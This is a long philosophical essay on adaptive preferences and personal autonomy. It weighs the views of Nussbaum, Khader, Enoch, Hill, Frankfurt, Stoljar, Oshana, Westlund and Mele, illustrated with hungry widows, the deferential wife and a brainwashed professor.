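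Her answer is a list of ten *central capabilities*: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, a relationship with other species, play, and control over one's environment. Governments should guarantee everyone at least a minimum of each, though nobody has to use them. The list would also apply to the plastic trees, since people in a world without other living things lack one of the ten whether or not they miss it.

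This is a content-based test, and Nussbaum defends it as one. Her example is a set of educational videos that the Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organisation, made to show women that they had more options. She says we would not call the videos progress if they had taught women to hide in the house all day. Both kinds of video could change women's preferences by the same means, so we must be judging the result. She accepts that a habitual preference against an item on the list doesn't count in deciding what society should provide, while an equally habitual preference for the item does.

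Nussbaum's argument shows that people who praise a process often rely on a view about where it should lead. But she still has to defend her list. She hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on it. As Begon points out, if we set aside the views of anyone who rejects an item, that agreement is partly guaranteed in advance.

Critics also find the approach disrespectful. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that the list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Her main answer to the charge of paternalism is that the state provides only opportunities. Terlazzo thinks this deals with half of the problem. Suppose a woman sincerely believes that politics is no business of women's. Nobody makes her vote, so the state respects her as someone with a life of her own to lead. But it still officially treats her idea of a good life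 as a mistake, and Terlazzo argues that people have a claim to respect on that score too. (Her own later theory defines adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy.)

No government could fully meet this demand. If it guarantees schooling for girls, it sides against parents who oppose it, and if it guarantees nothing, it sides with them. Terlazzo's objection has more force against treating people's views as symptoms of deprivation. A government can tell the woman that she is wrong about politics without telling her that deprivation has damaged her judgment.

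### Khader's three conditions

Serene Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, used examples from development projects to argue against dropping the list and saying only that deprived people's preferences are not autonomous. She thinks this approach, though it might seem more respectful, picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance, and that we need some theory of what is good for people.

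Her discussion of women like Sen's widows helps to explain why. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may have thought about it carefully. She may care more about their health than her own, or she may expect to need their help when she is old. There is nothing wrong with her reasoning, and it would be insulting to call her a defective agent. It would also be unhelpful, because an aid agency that thought she lacked autonomy might offer her counselling instead of the rice she needs.

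In a later book, which Robeyns quotes, Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions unfavourable to basic flourishing, and that we think nobody would have formed in favourable conditions. In another version, she says the preference would disappear if the person had better conditions or knew more of the facts.

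Two hypothetical widows, Kamala and Lata, illustrate how the conditions work. Both are hungry, eat one meal a day, and say they are content. Kamala eats little because there isn't enough rice and her children need it. Lata's family has taught her that widows need and deserve less food than other people.

The condition about flourishing concerns the content of a preference, and both women meet it because what they want is making them ill. Both also meet the condition about how a preference was formed, since they formed theirs in a place where food was short and women ate last. This second condition concerns process, although we need some idea of flourishing to recognise those circumstances as bad.

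The remaining condition separates Kamala from Lata. Properly described, Kamala's preference is that her children eat before she does when food is short. She would want the same in a prosperous household, where she would rarely miss a meal because of it, so her preference is not adaptive even though her hunger is urgent. Lata would probably change her mind after a few years among well-fed widows, or after talking to a good doctor, so hers is adaptive. This condition is also about process, but it concerns what would happen rather than what has happened. It requires a baseline that is usually guesswork, though here an agency could test part of the guess by supplying the rice.

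Some people would keep fasting even if they had plenty of food, perhaps for religious reasons, and Khader would not call their preference adaptive. That seems right, but it is hard to justify by flourishing alone, because the fast may harm them as much as Lata's diet harms her. The natural explanation is that the choice to fast is truly their own. If so, Khader's definition still relies on something like autonomy, and I see no way to apply it sensibly without that.

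According to Robeyns, Khader also warns that outsiders who use the definition may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off such as Kamala's, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A development worker who suspects that a preference such as Lata's is adaptive should first discuss with the people who hold it how it affects their lives, and then look for a way forward with them rather than overrule them.

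### Enoch on injustice

David Enoch returns to autonomy but places the problem outside the person's own reasoning. He proposes that Lata's preference is not fully autonomous because injustice helped to cause it. Her family wrongly taught her that widows deserve less, and she may have reasoned perfectly well from what they told her. This avoids much of the insult to her, since the people who treated her badly are at fault.

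It also makes the autonomy of a preference depend on who or what caused the deprivation. Suppose the people of one village learned to expect little because of a drought, and their neighbours learned the same because of a cruel landlord. Only the preferences of the landlord's tenants would be less than autonomous, although everyone would be equally hungry. The Bengal famine shows how hard this distinction can be to apply. Sen found that there was no less food per head in 1943 than in earlier years. He attributed such famines to people losing the means to get food, for example because they lost their jobs or their wages did not keep up with prices. That makes it harder to blame nature, but we would still have to decide who had wronged the widows before we could say whether their contentment was autonomous.

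So Enoch's proposal is of little use for deciding whom to feed, but it is much better for deciding when someone may use another person's consent to defend how they treat that person. If Lata's brother-in-law gives her less food and says that she never asks for more, we can reply that he and his family taught her not to ask.

The proposal also needs a limit, because injustice can produce admirable values. Being beaten by the police may lead a man to care about fair trials for the rest of his life. If any injustice in a value's history made that value suspect, we would have to discount his commitment along with Lata's.

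### Contentment with a disabled life

Many disabled people say they like their lives as they are, and outsiders have often explained this away as a coping mechanism. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach leads to the same mistake. If the list includes bodily health and the use of the senses, a disabled life appears to lack something central, and anyone content with it must have an adaptive preference. Barnes quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as writing that her world of touch "breathes and throbs with life".

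A woman who was born deaf might use sign language and have no wish to hear. Sen would look at what she can do, and would not treat her contentment as proof that she lacks nothing. But the result depends on how we describe what she can do. She can't hear speech, yet she can communicate as well as anyone if enough people around her sign. Her own account may be the best evidence of which description matters, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it because of Sen's doubts about satisfaction.

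Begon makes a similar reply on behalf of Nussbaum's list. Using one's senses need not mean using all five, and Nussbaum insists that disabled people can and should have every capability on the list. Begon adds that deaf people's losses in most societies, such as the lack of suitable education or work, arise because hearing people arranged things for themselves. She quotes Elizabeth Anderson's observation that deaf people do not demand compensation for the misery of being unable to hear. They insist that sign language is as valuable as speech. This reply is persuasive, but it interprets the list in light of what deaf people say. A reader who consulted only hearing people might interpret the same words quite differently.

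Khader's definition gives the right answer if we apply the condition about flourishing honestly, because a deaf life is consistent with basic flourishing. It is easier to misjudge whether she would have the same preference in better conditions. Most people who can hear would hate to lose their hearing, but this shows only that people tend to be attached to the life they know. An outsider who concludes from it that she would feel the same if she had ever heard is probably as attached to a familiar life as she is.

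Enoch's proposal can handle the case of someone who was born deaf, since no injustice was involved. It also explains why we should be more suspicious if, after years of employers turning her away, she says that deaf people don't need jobs. But suppose she lost her hearing because a factory owner ignored safety rules, and she has since built a life that she loves. It would be odd to say that her love of it is less her own than if she had lost her hearing to a fever. Barnes's own view avoids this result more easily, because she treats disability as a fact about the person, like their sex or sexuality, and distrusts preferences that come from social wrongs. On that view, we can accept the deaf woman's attachment to deafness while distrusting her resignation about work.

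Begon thinks much of the quarrel comes from using one term for two things. A preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, as when a kidnap victim grows fond of the kidnapper, or a poor guide to what people are due as a matter of justice. Kamala's willingness to go hungry may be the best choice open to her, but it gives the government no reason to feed her or other widows less. When drawing up the list of capabilities, Begon would set aside a preference if the person formed it without ever having had the opportunity in question. This test is less circular than Nussbaum's because it requires only that the person has had the opportunity, not that they value it.

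This is the most useful distinction in the debate, because it lets us discount a preference for one purpose without judging the person's competence. One awkward consequence is that Begon would also set aside the view of someone who has lived with unavoidable chronic pain and thinks that freedom from pain is inessential to a good life. No one can give this person the experience of living without pain, so the exclusion is permanent. Begon replies that few people in that position hold such a view. Fairness would also require applying the rule in the other direction, by giving little weight to hearing people's opinions about what it is like to be deaf.

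### Asking a generation raised in scarcity

Suppose that Lata's granddaughters grow up during decades of shortage. They eat once a day, few of them can read, and they tell anyone who asks that they are satisfied. On Sen's argument, an interviewer would do better to ask what they ate yesterday and how far away the nearest doctor is, and to weigh and measure them. The interviewer should see them alone, since some may be afraid to complain. Khader's conditions are also a reason to ask what they would do with more food, and what they would have to give up to send a child to school. The answers could help distinguish a girl who misses school because her family needs her wages from one who thinks that reading is for boys.

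Opening a school might not be enough to find out what the granddaughters want. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of British people born in 1970. Even among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. So if the granddaughters turn down a place at school, that is weak evidence about what they would want after a childhood with enough food and decent teaching.

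Under Begon's test, their answer would be better evidence if they had some experience of the opportunities they are rejecting. Nussbaum similarly trusts people's judgments more when they are free from intimidation, secure against desperate want and able to learn about the world. So someone has to provide food, safety and education before asking. If some of the granddaughters grow up with all of these and then choose to live on one meal a day in a convent, we no longer have any reason to discount their choice as a product of scarcity.

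Begon's account of how much to provide has a problem when standards fall. She holds that the central capabilities change over time, because they depend on what people can reasonably expect. Someone in the sixteenth century who had the health care of the day was not missing anything that justice required, but a twentieth-century widow in the same condition was. This is sensible when standards are rising, since nobody in 1550 could have supplied antibiotics. But when standards fall, it has the perverse result that a generation could use up its successors' resources, lower what they can reasonably expect, and so reduce what they are due. The standard for the granddaughters should therefore include what their predecessors could have left them. Enoch's proposal supports this. If those predecessors acted unjustly, the injustice is part of the history of their descendants' contentment, so that contentment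 is no reason to lower the standard.

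## The deferential wife and whether autonomous values must have a certain content

Lata, the widow whose family had taught her that she deserved less food, was visibly hungry. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman who is devoted to serving her husband and shows no such obvious damage. She buys the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants to see and has sex with him whenever he is in the mood. She willingly moves to another city so that he can take a more attractive job, and thinks her own friendships hardly matter by comparison. She tends not to form interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his.

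Hill ruled out some easy explanations for the wife's deference. In the passage Garnett quotes in *Ghost-Written Lives*, she doesn't defer in exchange for her husband giving way on other matters. Nor does she serve him in order to be happy, although she is happy. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, quotes a further part in which the wife answers feminists. She agrees that women are the equals of men, if not their superiors, and just believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family.

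Hill criticized the deferential wife for being servile. In *Servility and self-respect*, Hill (1991) suggested that people may have a duty to themselves not to be servile, though he admitted that outsiders seem to have no right to complain if someone sacrifices only her own interests. Hill (2012) later wrote in *Self-respect reconsidered* that such a person either doesn't know that she is an equal or values that status less than she should. This criticism is content-based because it finds fault with what she thinks of herself. Other philosophers have since used her case to test theories of autonomy, by asking whether her devotion is really her own.

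Marina Oshana added the example of a woman in Afghanistan under the Taliban, before 2001, who believes that her religion requires her to be subservient and embraces the role. In Oshana's description, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, the woman is not allowed to support herself, and she has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling. She has to wear a burqa in public and can travel only with a male relative. She would be punished swiftly and harshly for any show of independence. Herr, in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*, notes that Oshana is nevertheless willing to suppose that the woman is psychologically healthy, sincere and able to reflect critically.

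A later generation might resemble either woman. If it gladly gave up something its predecessors had fought for, they would have to decide whether to accept this choice as reflecting the generation's own values or look for a flaw in those values. On a content-neutral account, they could find a flaw only in how the generation formed or endorsed its values. On a substantive account, they could also consider the values themselves, what members of the generation think of themselves, or how much power they have over their lives.

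### Frankfurt, Dworkin and the test of endorsement

The best-known content-neutral account comes from Harry Frankfurt, who first proposed it as a theory of free will. He distinguishes first-order desires (to do or have something) from second-order desires (about one's own desires). His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has rejected, so he isn't free. In Frankfurt's later work, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it.

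Hill's deferential wife easily passes this test of autonomy. She wants to please her husband, she is glad to want this, and she has no rival desire that she would rather act on. A wife who sometimes resented giving up her career would seem less autonomous, because she would partly object to her own deference. So the more completely a person has absorbed the habit of deferring, the more autonomous she appears.

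Garnett explains why small repairs to the test won't change this. Frankfurt and others who take a similar approach identify a person's real self by how her attitudes fit together, for example by which ones she endorses or reasons from. This approach is reasonable, because the alternative is to imagine a true self unrelated to her actual psychology. But human psychology is so flexible that a person can endorse her other attitudes on the basis of almost any attitude, including a belief in her own duty to obey.

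Oshana's woman passes Frankfurt's test for the same reason, since she considers her subservience sacred. The threat of punishment makes no difference, because the test concerns only the relations among her own attitudes.

Gerald Dworkin's account does address threats. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, quotes his definition of autonomy as a capacity to "reflect critically" on one's first-order preferences and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Dworkin also requires *procedural independence*, meaning that the person exercises this capacity free from coercion, manipulation and similar influences.

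Oshana's woman might fail this condition. If she came to revere subservience because the authorities beat women who didn't, her reflection was not independent. But she may have held the same beliefs before the Taliban took power, and might go on living by them if the punishments stopped. In that case the threats restrict what she can do but don't explain what she values, and her value seems to meet the condition even though she isn't free to abandon it.

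It is harder to find anything in Hill's story that would make the wife fail. Nobody threatened her, so the problem could only lie in her upbringing. If her parents slapped her for having opinions, or kept her from knowing that other women lived differently, Dworkin's condition would count against her devotion. But she may have picked up her ideals as most people do, from stories, praise and the example of adults she loved. Suppose two families use these methods, one to teach a daughter to serve her husband and the other to teach a daughter to be her husband's equal. Since both used the same methods, anyone who says that only the first family manipulated its daughter is objecting to what it taught her.

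Requirements about a value's history can have a similar problem. John Christman asks whether a person would have resisted a value if she had paid attention to how it was developing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Paul Benson's reply that people with deeply ingrained norms probably wouldn't have resisted them.

### Adding norms, self-worth or power

Many readers still feel that both women lack autonomy. Natalie Stoljar called this feeling the feminist intuition and built an argument on it in 2000. She considered a study of women who had risked an unwanted pregnancy by not using contraception. Many had weighed the costs and benefits for themselves, so they could meet the usual content-neutral conditions. But some of those costs and benefits depended on norms, such as that a decent woman doesn't plan to have sex. Stoljar argued that feminists would judge that these women had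 not chosen autonomously, and that content-neutral accounts couldn't explain why, because the women's reflection was not flawed. She thought the best explanation was that they had acted on false and oppressive norms about women. She concluded that whether a choice is autonomous must depend partly on the norms behind it.

According to Daventry, Stoljar's theory implies that Hill's wife isn't autonomous insofar as she acts on the false norm that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men. It isn't clear that she does, since she believes that men and women are equals with different roles. A critic would have to show that her belief about roles is false too, which is what she and feminists already disagree about.

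The argument also depends heavily on the intuition. Someone who thinks the women in the study chose unwisely but autonomously has little reason to accept the rest. Garnett raises a deeper problem for theories of this kind. To be theories of autonomy, they need to explain why acting on a false norm is a failure to govern oneself, and not only a failure to get things right.

Benson's requirement of self-worth is easier to connect with self-government. His example is a woman who is excitable, imaginative and prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She comes to believe him, for reasons the medical establishment accepts, and loses confidence in herself. She can still reason well, but she no longer regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. Benson concludes that this makes her less free.

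Benson's condition is substantive, but it constrains choices only indirectly, because a woman with enough self-worth could autonomously choose almost anything. Knutzen illustrates the difference between direct and indirect constraints with Adam and Eve. If they are autonomous only as long as they don't eat the fruit, the constraint on their choice is direct. If they are autonomous only when they can appreciate the reasons for and against eating it, the constraint is indirect, and they can eat it autonomously.

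That makes it uncertain whether Hill's wife fails the test. She fails if she defers because she thinks her judgment is worthless. But she is proud of how well she fills her role, and Benson (2011) says in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* that his view leaves plenty of room for people whose sense of their worth isn't liberal or egalitarian. The test therefore identifies the doctor's wife more reliably than Hill's.

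In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argued that autonomy depends on a person's relations with other people as well as her psychology. In her later book, Oshana argues that a person is autonomous only if she has actual power over the matters that shape her life. The Afghan woman lacks this power because she can follow her own plans only as long as someone else permits it. Oshana thinks Hill's deferential wife isn't autonomous either, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". On this view, a man who has just left prison and longs to go back is autonomous because he now controls his own life, whatever he wants to do with it.

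According to Herr, Oshana allows that the Afghan woman's original decision to embrace subservience might be autonomous as a single choice, even though her life as a whole is not. Oshana's test measures how much power the woman has now, not how she came to think as she does, so unlike Stoljar's test, it may give no reason to discount her values.

Garnett develops a similar distinction. In Garnett's sense, deferring to someone means treating that person's wishes as weighty reasons for action, whatever those wishes are. A person may autonomously choose a life of deference, but that life has less autonomy in it because someone else now makes many of her decisions. This explains well why people disagree about whether the wife in Hill's example is autonomous, since those who say she is are thinking of her choice, while the others are thinking of the life that follows.

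### The charge of hidden content

Critics suspect that substantive accounts present a disagreement about values as a discovery about autonomy. Someone who thinks the wife is wrong to defer can say that her deference isn't really hers, and so seem to defend her autonomy while dismissing her opinion. Christman says that if a woman has accepted subservience out of sincere and reflective religious devotion, denying her autonomy comes close to silencing her.

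We can use the two families to test whether a theory's verdict depends on the content of a person's values. We keep the history, reflection and circumstances the same, swap one value for its opposite, and see whether the verdict changes. Stoljar's theory fails because the daughter who learned to serve acts on an oppressive norm and the daughter who learned equality doesn't. Benson's does better, since either daughter might think herself competent to answer for what she does. Oshana's also passes as long as both women have the same power over their lives. But it treats people who have given up that power as less autonomous however they feel about it, and Christman objects that this commits Oshana to an egalitarian ideal that reasonable people can reject.

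Knutzen partly defends letting mistakes about values undermine autonomy, because Knutzen thinks it is arbitrary to count only mistakes about facts. If the wife served her husband only because he had lied to her about the law, most people would think her devotion less autonomous. It is fair to ask why a false belief about what women owe their husbands couldn't have the same effect.

Deceiving a woman about the law may not be deeply different from deceiving her about her duties, but the distinction matters in practice for anyone judging another generation. People who disagree about women's duties can often still agree on what the law was, and so assess whether someone was deceived about it. If they first have to settle what women's duties are, examining how the value formed adds very little.

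Marilyn Friedman argues that if the two kinds of account are otherwise about equally convincing, we should prefer the content-neutral kind, because demanding accounts lead people to regard more of their neighbours as failures at personhood. Daventry thinks this complaint about disrespect puts things in the wrong order. It is disrespectful to deny that the wife is autonomous if she is, but whether she is autonomous is the point in dispute. Nobody rejects a moral theory as disrespectful just because it counts many people as immoral. James Rocha, in a comment published alongside Benson's, adds that we could owe respect to everyone capable of autonomy, including those who haven't achieved it. We would then have to reason with the wife instead of coercing or brainwashing her.

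These replies show that substantive accounts need not be insulting, but people may still misjudge values they dislike. Oshana's example shows how easily that can happen. Herr cites Elaheh Rostami-Povey's finding that most Afghan women resisted the Taliban, openly or subtly, while the minority who agreed with the Taliban had higher status and helped suppress other women. So there may have been few women, if any, like the one Oshana imagined.

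Herr suggests looking instead at the women's mosque movement in Egypt, which the anthropologist Saba Mahmood studied. Its members cultivate modesty, patience in hardship and fear of God, and don't challenge men's authority in religious organisations. But they also organised their own religious lessons, first at home and then in mosques, where they held public meetings for the first time in Egyptian history. Their example shows that an outsider can't infer a lack of reflection or initiative from a belief in obedience, though it doesn't prove that their values are autonomous.

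Content-neutral accounts aren't always neutral either. Friedman says that a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of religious norms she truly cares about can meet the minimum threshold for autonomy, but that women who reject such norms are more autonomous. If both have reflected equally well, it is hard to see what could make one more autonomous than the other except the content of their norms.

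### Answering for a commitment

Andrea Westlund tries to explain what may be wrong with Hill's deferential wife without ruling out any way of life. On Westlund's account, an autonomous person holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her. She feels that she owes some response to a legitimate challenge and accepts that she may be unable to defend herself. She doesn't have to win the argument or change her mind.

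Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, says that some people defer so deeply that they can't answer for their own commitments. They treat every challenge as a question for the person they defer to. Suppose Hill's deferential wife learned that her husband had become a feminist and thought women shouldn't serve their husbands. If she dropped her belief about women's roles at once, simply because he had, then it was never a commitment she could answer for herself. If she told him he was mistaken, she would show the independence Westlund has in mind, even though she would be defending her deference to him.

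Herr reports that Westlund's earlier work treated the wife as a clear case of deep deference. But Hill's full description leaves open whether she is one, because the wife answers feminists with her own view of women's roles. Westlund also distinguishes two women who both accept subordination under the Taliban, and counts as autonomous only the one who is prepared to respond to critics.

Benson argues that this account also makes a hidden demand on the content of people's values, since people disagree about whether they owe their critics an answer. Westlund replies that people only have to be answerable in practice, whether or not they believe in answerability, just as someone can satisfy Frankfurt's test without endorsing his theory. That is a good reply to the charge that she imposes a moral ideal, but her account still depends on some standard for which challenges are legitimate.

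Stoljar's more serious objection is that people learn to answer challenges through education and open debate, so girls who can't go to school may never develop the disposition to answer them, and those who develop it may never get to use it. Westlund accepts that some people will go unchallenged, but insists that someone who would listen to an objection is different from someone who wouldn't. She is probably right, but outsiders would find it hard to tell them apart until somebody objected.

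### Judging the options instead of the choice

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, places substantive requirements on the options a person has, not on the one she prefers, so a life of service need not be non-autonomous in itself. In a society where Hill's wife could have had a career, kept her own money and lived alone without disgrace, her devotion to her husband could be autonomous. Oshana's woman has no such alternatives, so she isn't sufficiently autonomous even if she holds the same ideal.

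This avoids much of the insult that Terlazzo found in Nussbaum's list, and it passes the check with the two families, because daughters with the same options get the same verdict whichever ideal they choose. Someone still has to judge content when deciding which options are enough, for instance whether a woman needs the chance to divorce or only the chance to stay single. But people can often agree that an option should exist while disagreeing about whether anyone should take it. A devout wife, for example, may never want a divorce and still be glad that her sister could get one.

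A harder problem is that a person may be legally free to choose an option but find it unthinkable. If the deferential wife in Hill's example grew up believing that only wicked women have careers, job advertisements in her newspaper did little to widen her choice. Requiring that she be able to consider the options seriously would help, but it would also bring back the question of which upbringings are acceptable. Westlund's condition is useful here because a woman who can explain why she rejected a career has at least treated it as something she might have done.

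### A generation that votes away a liberty

Suppose the town charter from the first section also lets all residents choose their work and where they live. Later generations come to care more about harmony than choice. After three years of open debate, four-fifths of the great-grandchildren vote to let a council assign everyone a job and a house. Nobody threatened or deceived them, and the majority are proud of the decision. Should the founders have made those freedoms impossible to repeal?

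On Frankfurt's account, the founders can't dismiss the new value as alien to the majority, because its members endorse it wholeheartedly. Dworkin's condition would let the founders protect the process by writing bans on bribery and intimidation into the charter and requiring a long debate before any such vote. But if the great-grandchildren met these conditions, the theory of autonomy would give the founders no grounds for discounting the result.

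The founders might have other grounds. Hill's wife gives up only her own interests, whereas the majority also gives up the liberty of the one-fifth who voted against it. The majority's endorsement can't make the dissenters' obedience autonomous. The founders could therefore let people put themselves under the council's authority one by one and protect those who refuse. They could also require a new vote every twenty years, because children who grow up under the council will have had no part in the original decision.

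Stoljar's approach would let the founders discount more. They might conclude that the vote rested on a false and oppressive norm, such as that ordinary people are unfit to run their own lives, and so discount it however careful the debate had been. But they would have to identify the false norms themselves, and founders in 1850 might well have counted the idea that wives need not obey their husbands as one.

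Under Benson's test, the vote would deserve less deference if people had come to think themselves incompetent, as the doctor's wife did, than if they just preferred a quieter life. The founders couldn't tell people's reasons from the ballots, but they could pay for schools that teach children to trust their own judgment.

Oshana's account could support a permanent ban. Even if everyone in town voted autonomously for the council, they would then lack control over where they lived and what they did all day. The founders might think preventing this was worth overruling the voters. But they would be restricting an autonomous choice to preserve autonomous lives, and they would need an argument that the lives matter more, which Oshana's definition doesn't supply.

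Westlund's and Terlazzo's conditions suit a charter better, because the founders can meet them without deciding in advance what the town should value. The founders could keep residents answerable for their commitments by protecting the right to criticise the council and leaving behind a written argument for choosing one's own work. They could keep alternatives available by guaranteeing the right to move away, and perhaps by reserving a district where people still find their own jobs. If these protections lapsed, later praise for the council would deserve less weight, even if it were sincere.

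Under a strictly content-neutral test, the founders still have no grounds to reject a cruel value that people reach freely. If Garnett is right about how flexible people are, no improvement in the procedure can remove this problem. A generation might debate honestly, hear every objection and still wholeheartedly endorse contempt for strangers. Founders who had promised to defer to any value that passed their test would then have to give this contempt the same weight as kindness reached in the same way. To avoid this, they would have to show that a good process never leads to repugnant values, which nobody has done, or add a condition about content.

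They could still forbid attacks on strangers, but they couldn't justify the ban by saying that the contempt isn't really their descendants' own.

Never deferring to a value we find repugnant would also be a mistake. Under that rule, most Americans of a century ago would have discounted their descendants' acceptance of interracial marriage, however freely and carefully those descendants came to it.

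## Two professors with the same values, one of them brainwashed

Critics of Hill's deferential wife disagree about whether the problem is what she values or how she came to value it. In 1995 the philosopher Alfred Mele described two characters who value the same thing, and nobody objects to what they value. This lets us consider how a value was formed separately from its content.

Ann is a philosopher who made herself devoted to her work. She works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. Beth has thought about her priorities for years, and believes that long days in the office would ruin a life she finds rich and varied. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then a team of brainwashers to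 give Beth a copy of Ann's values and erase any of Beth's own values that would compete with them. In Cyr's version, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Beth then stays late to review a journal manuscript, which she would not have done before the brainwashing.

Beth keeps her own memories but now shares the values that lead Ann to stay late. If Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's isn't, the difference must lie in their pasts. Much of the debate is about moral responsibility, meaning whether Beth deserves credit or blame for what she now does. A similar question is whether her new values are really hers.

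### Frankfurt's reply

Harry Frankfurt, whose test of endorsement the deferential wife easily passed, thinks that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). His only other requirement is that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's mind. Beth meets both requirements, since the brainwashers removed whatever would have clashed with her new priorities.

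Some philosophers accept this result even in much nastier cases. Manuel Vargas imagines that the brainwashers give Beth evil values for a single day, and he holds her responsible for what she does that day because she acts with control and ill will. David Brink imagines a woman called Fig, whose psychosis has left her unable to respond properly to reasons. Manipulators restore that ability, and she then kills a man called Plum. Brink says she is no more excused than any other killer.

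Brink's example shows that manipulation can add to a person's abilities, but it doesn't help much with Beth's case. Fig gained the capacity to weigh reasons, while Beth already had that capacity and lost the priorities she had reached by using it.

Frankfurt's position also makes the dean too easy to defend. The more thoroughly his team erases Beth's old values, the more wholehearted she becomes, and so the stronger her claim to the new ones. But Frankfurt is right that Beth has to live with the mind she has now, so her wholeheartedness is a reason to leave her alone. If the university locked her out of the building at six to protect her old self, she would be the one who suffered.

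Having the same values as Ann does not make Beth someone to learn from. Suppose the department is debating whether a life of constant work is worth living, and asks its members. Ann has lived that way for years and can report what it is like. The morning after the brainwashing, Beth would say the same things with equal conviction, but she would only be repeating Ann's opinion, and her colleagues would be wrong to count it as a second one.

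### Mele's bypassing condition

Mele thinks history matters because of how the brainwashers got their result. If the dean had argued with Beth about the pleasures of philosophy, she could have weighed what he said and rejected it. The brainwashers instead bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* uses the term *bypassing views* for views that treat this as an important part of what separates manipulated people from others.

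Mele now states a more exact condition, which concerns responsibility for actions. A person is not responsible for doing something if all of the following are true:

- For years her values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not to blame, radically changed them and made the action attractive.
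- She now cannot bring herself to act otherwise, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

The clearest example is a woman who has become kind through hard work and wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. Beth's case is milder, and we might doubt that her old values kept her from even wanting to work late. Cyr still takes the condition to apply to her.

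Mele's condition rules out certain histories but does not require any particular good one. Mele is cautious here because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of values and the ability to drop any of them at once. If she is possible, her values might be her own even though she has no past. Similarly, a generation whose records burned in a war could not show how it came by its values, but under Mele's condition that alone would be no reason to discount them.

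Mele allows that after a year of hard philosophical work, Beth might reflect on her new values and embrace them as part of a life that supports what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers left alone. Cyr asks why she couldn't do this on the first day. A reasonable answer is that on the first day she knew nothing about living this way, and after a year she knows its tiring weeks and neglected friends as well as its pleasures. But the year helps only because some of her old values survived. If the brainwashers had replaced all of them, she would be judging her experience entirely by standards they had given her.

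Another difficulty is that influence comes in degrees. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has resolved to give up snacks. A prankster flashes a hidden message that gives him a moderate craving, like those he usually resists, and this time he gives in. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is still responsible. Cyr points out that we could gradually strengthen the influence until Carl was in Beth's position, and that it is hard to believe his responsibility would vanish all at once.

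Cyr's solution is that a bad history reduces a person's responsibility without removing it. People have less control over actions that come from a character they have only by luck, so Beth deserves some credit for the review, but less than Ann would. Her responsibility grows as she reflects on her new values and reshapes them. Cyr says the same about a despicable man who suddenly reforms and does a good deed, although no one brainwashed him. This view fits discounting well, because we can give a value less weight without dismissing it.

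### Christman's test of alienation

John Christman also thinks history matters, but he gives the person concerned more say in how it matters. His early account, discussed earlier with the deferential wife, focused on whether she would have resisted a value while it was developing. His later account, in *The Politics of Persons*, focuses on whether she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person lives autonomously if sustained reflection does not alienate her from her way of life.

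Suppose someone tells Beth what the dean did. She might be horrified and feel that her love of philosophy isn't really hers, so it would fail Christman's test. But she might instead say that he should have asked first, and that she is glad he did it anyway. That answer would come from a mind the brainwashers had designed, and they had erased the attachments that would have made her angry. Christman can reply that the brainwashing distorted her reflection, since he requires reflection to be free of such distortions. But then he is relying on much the same fact as Mele, that someone bypassed her judgment.

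The test does better with Ann. Perhaps she discovers that her devotion began as an attempt to please a father who was affectionate only when she came top of the class. Nobody bypassed her judgment in Mele's sense, but she may still feel that the life she has led is not her own. Christman lets her disown the value for that reason, and would let another woman with the same father who did not feel this way keep it. A drawback is that ownership then depends partly on temperament, so a thick-skinned person will own values that a sensitive person with the same history does not.

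Most people never examine the origins of their values closely enough to learn how they would react to them. Christman himself warns in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that some accounts of autonomy may require more self-understanding than people usually have. His test therefore has to be hypothetical, and someone judging another generation would have to guess how its members would respond to a history that most of them have never read.

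### Two definitions of manipulation

The dean's treatment of Beth is global manipulation, the term *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) uses for rewriting most or all of a person's mind. Ordinary manipulation is more like flattery or nagging, and philosophers disagree about how to define it.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

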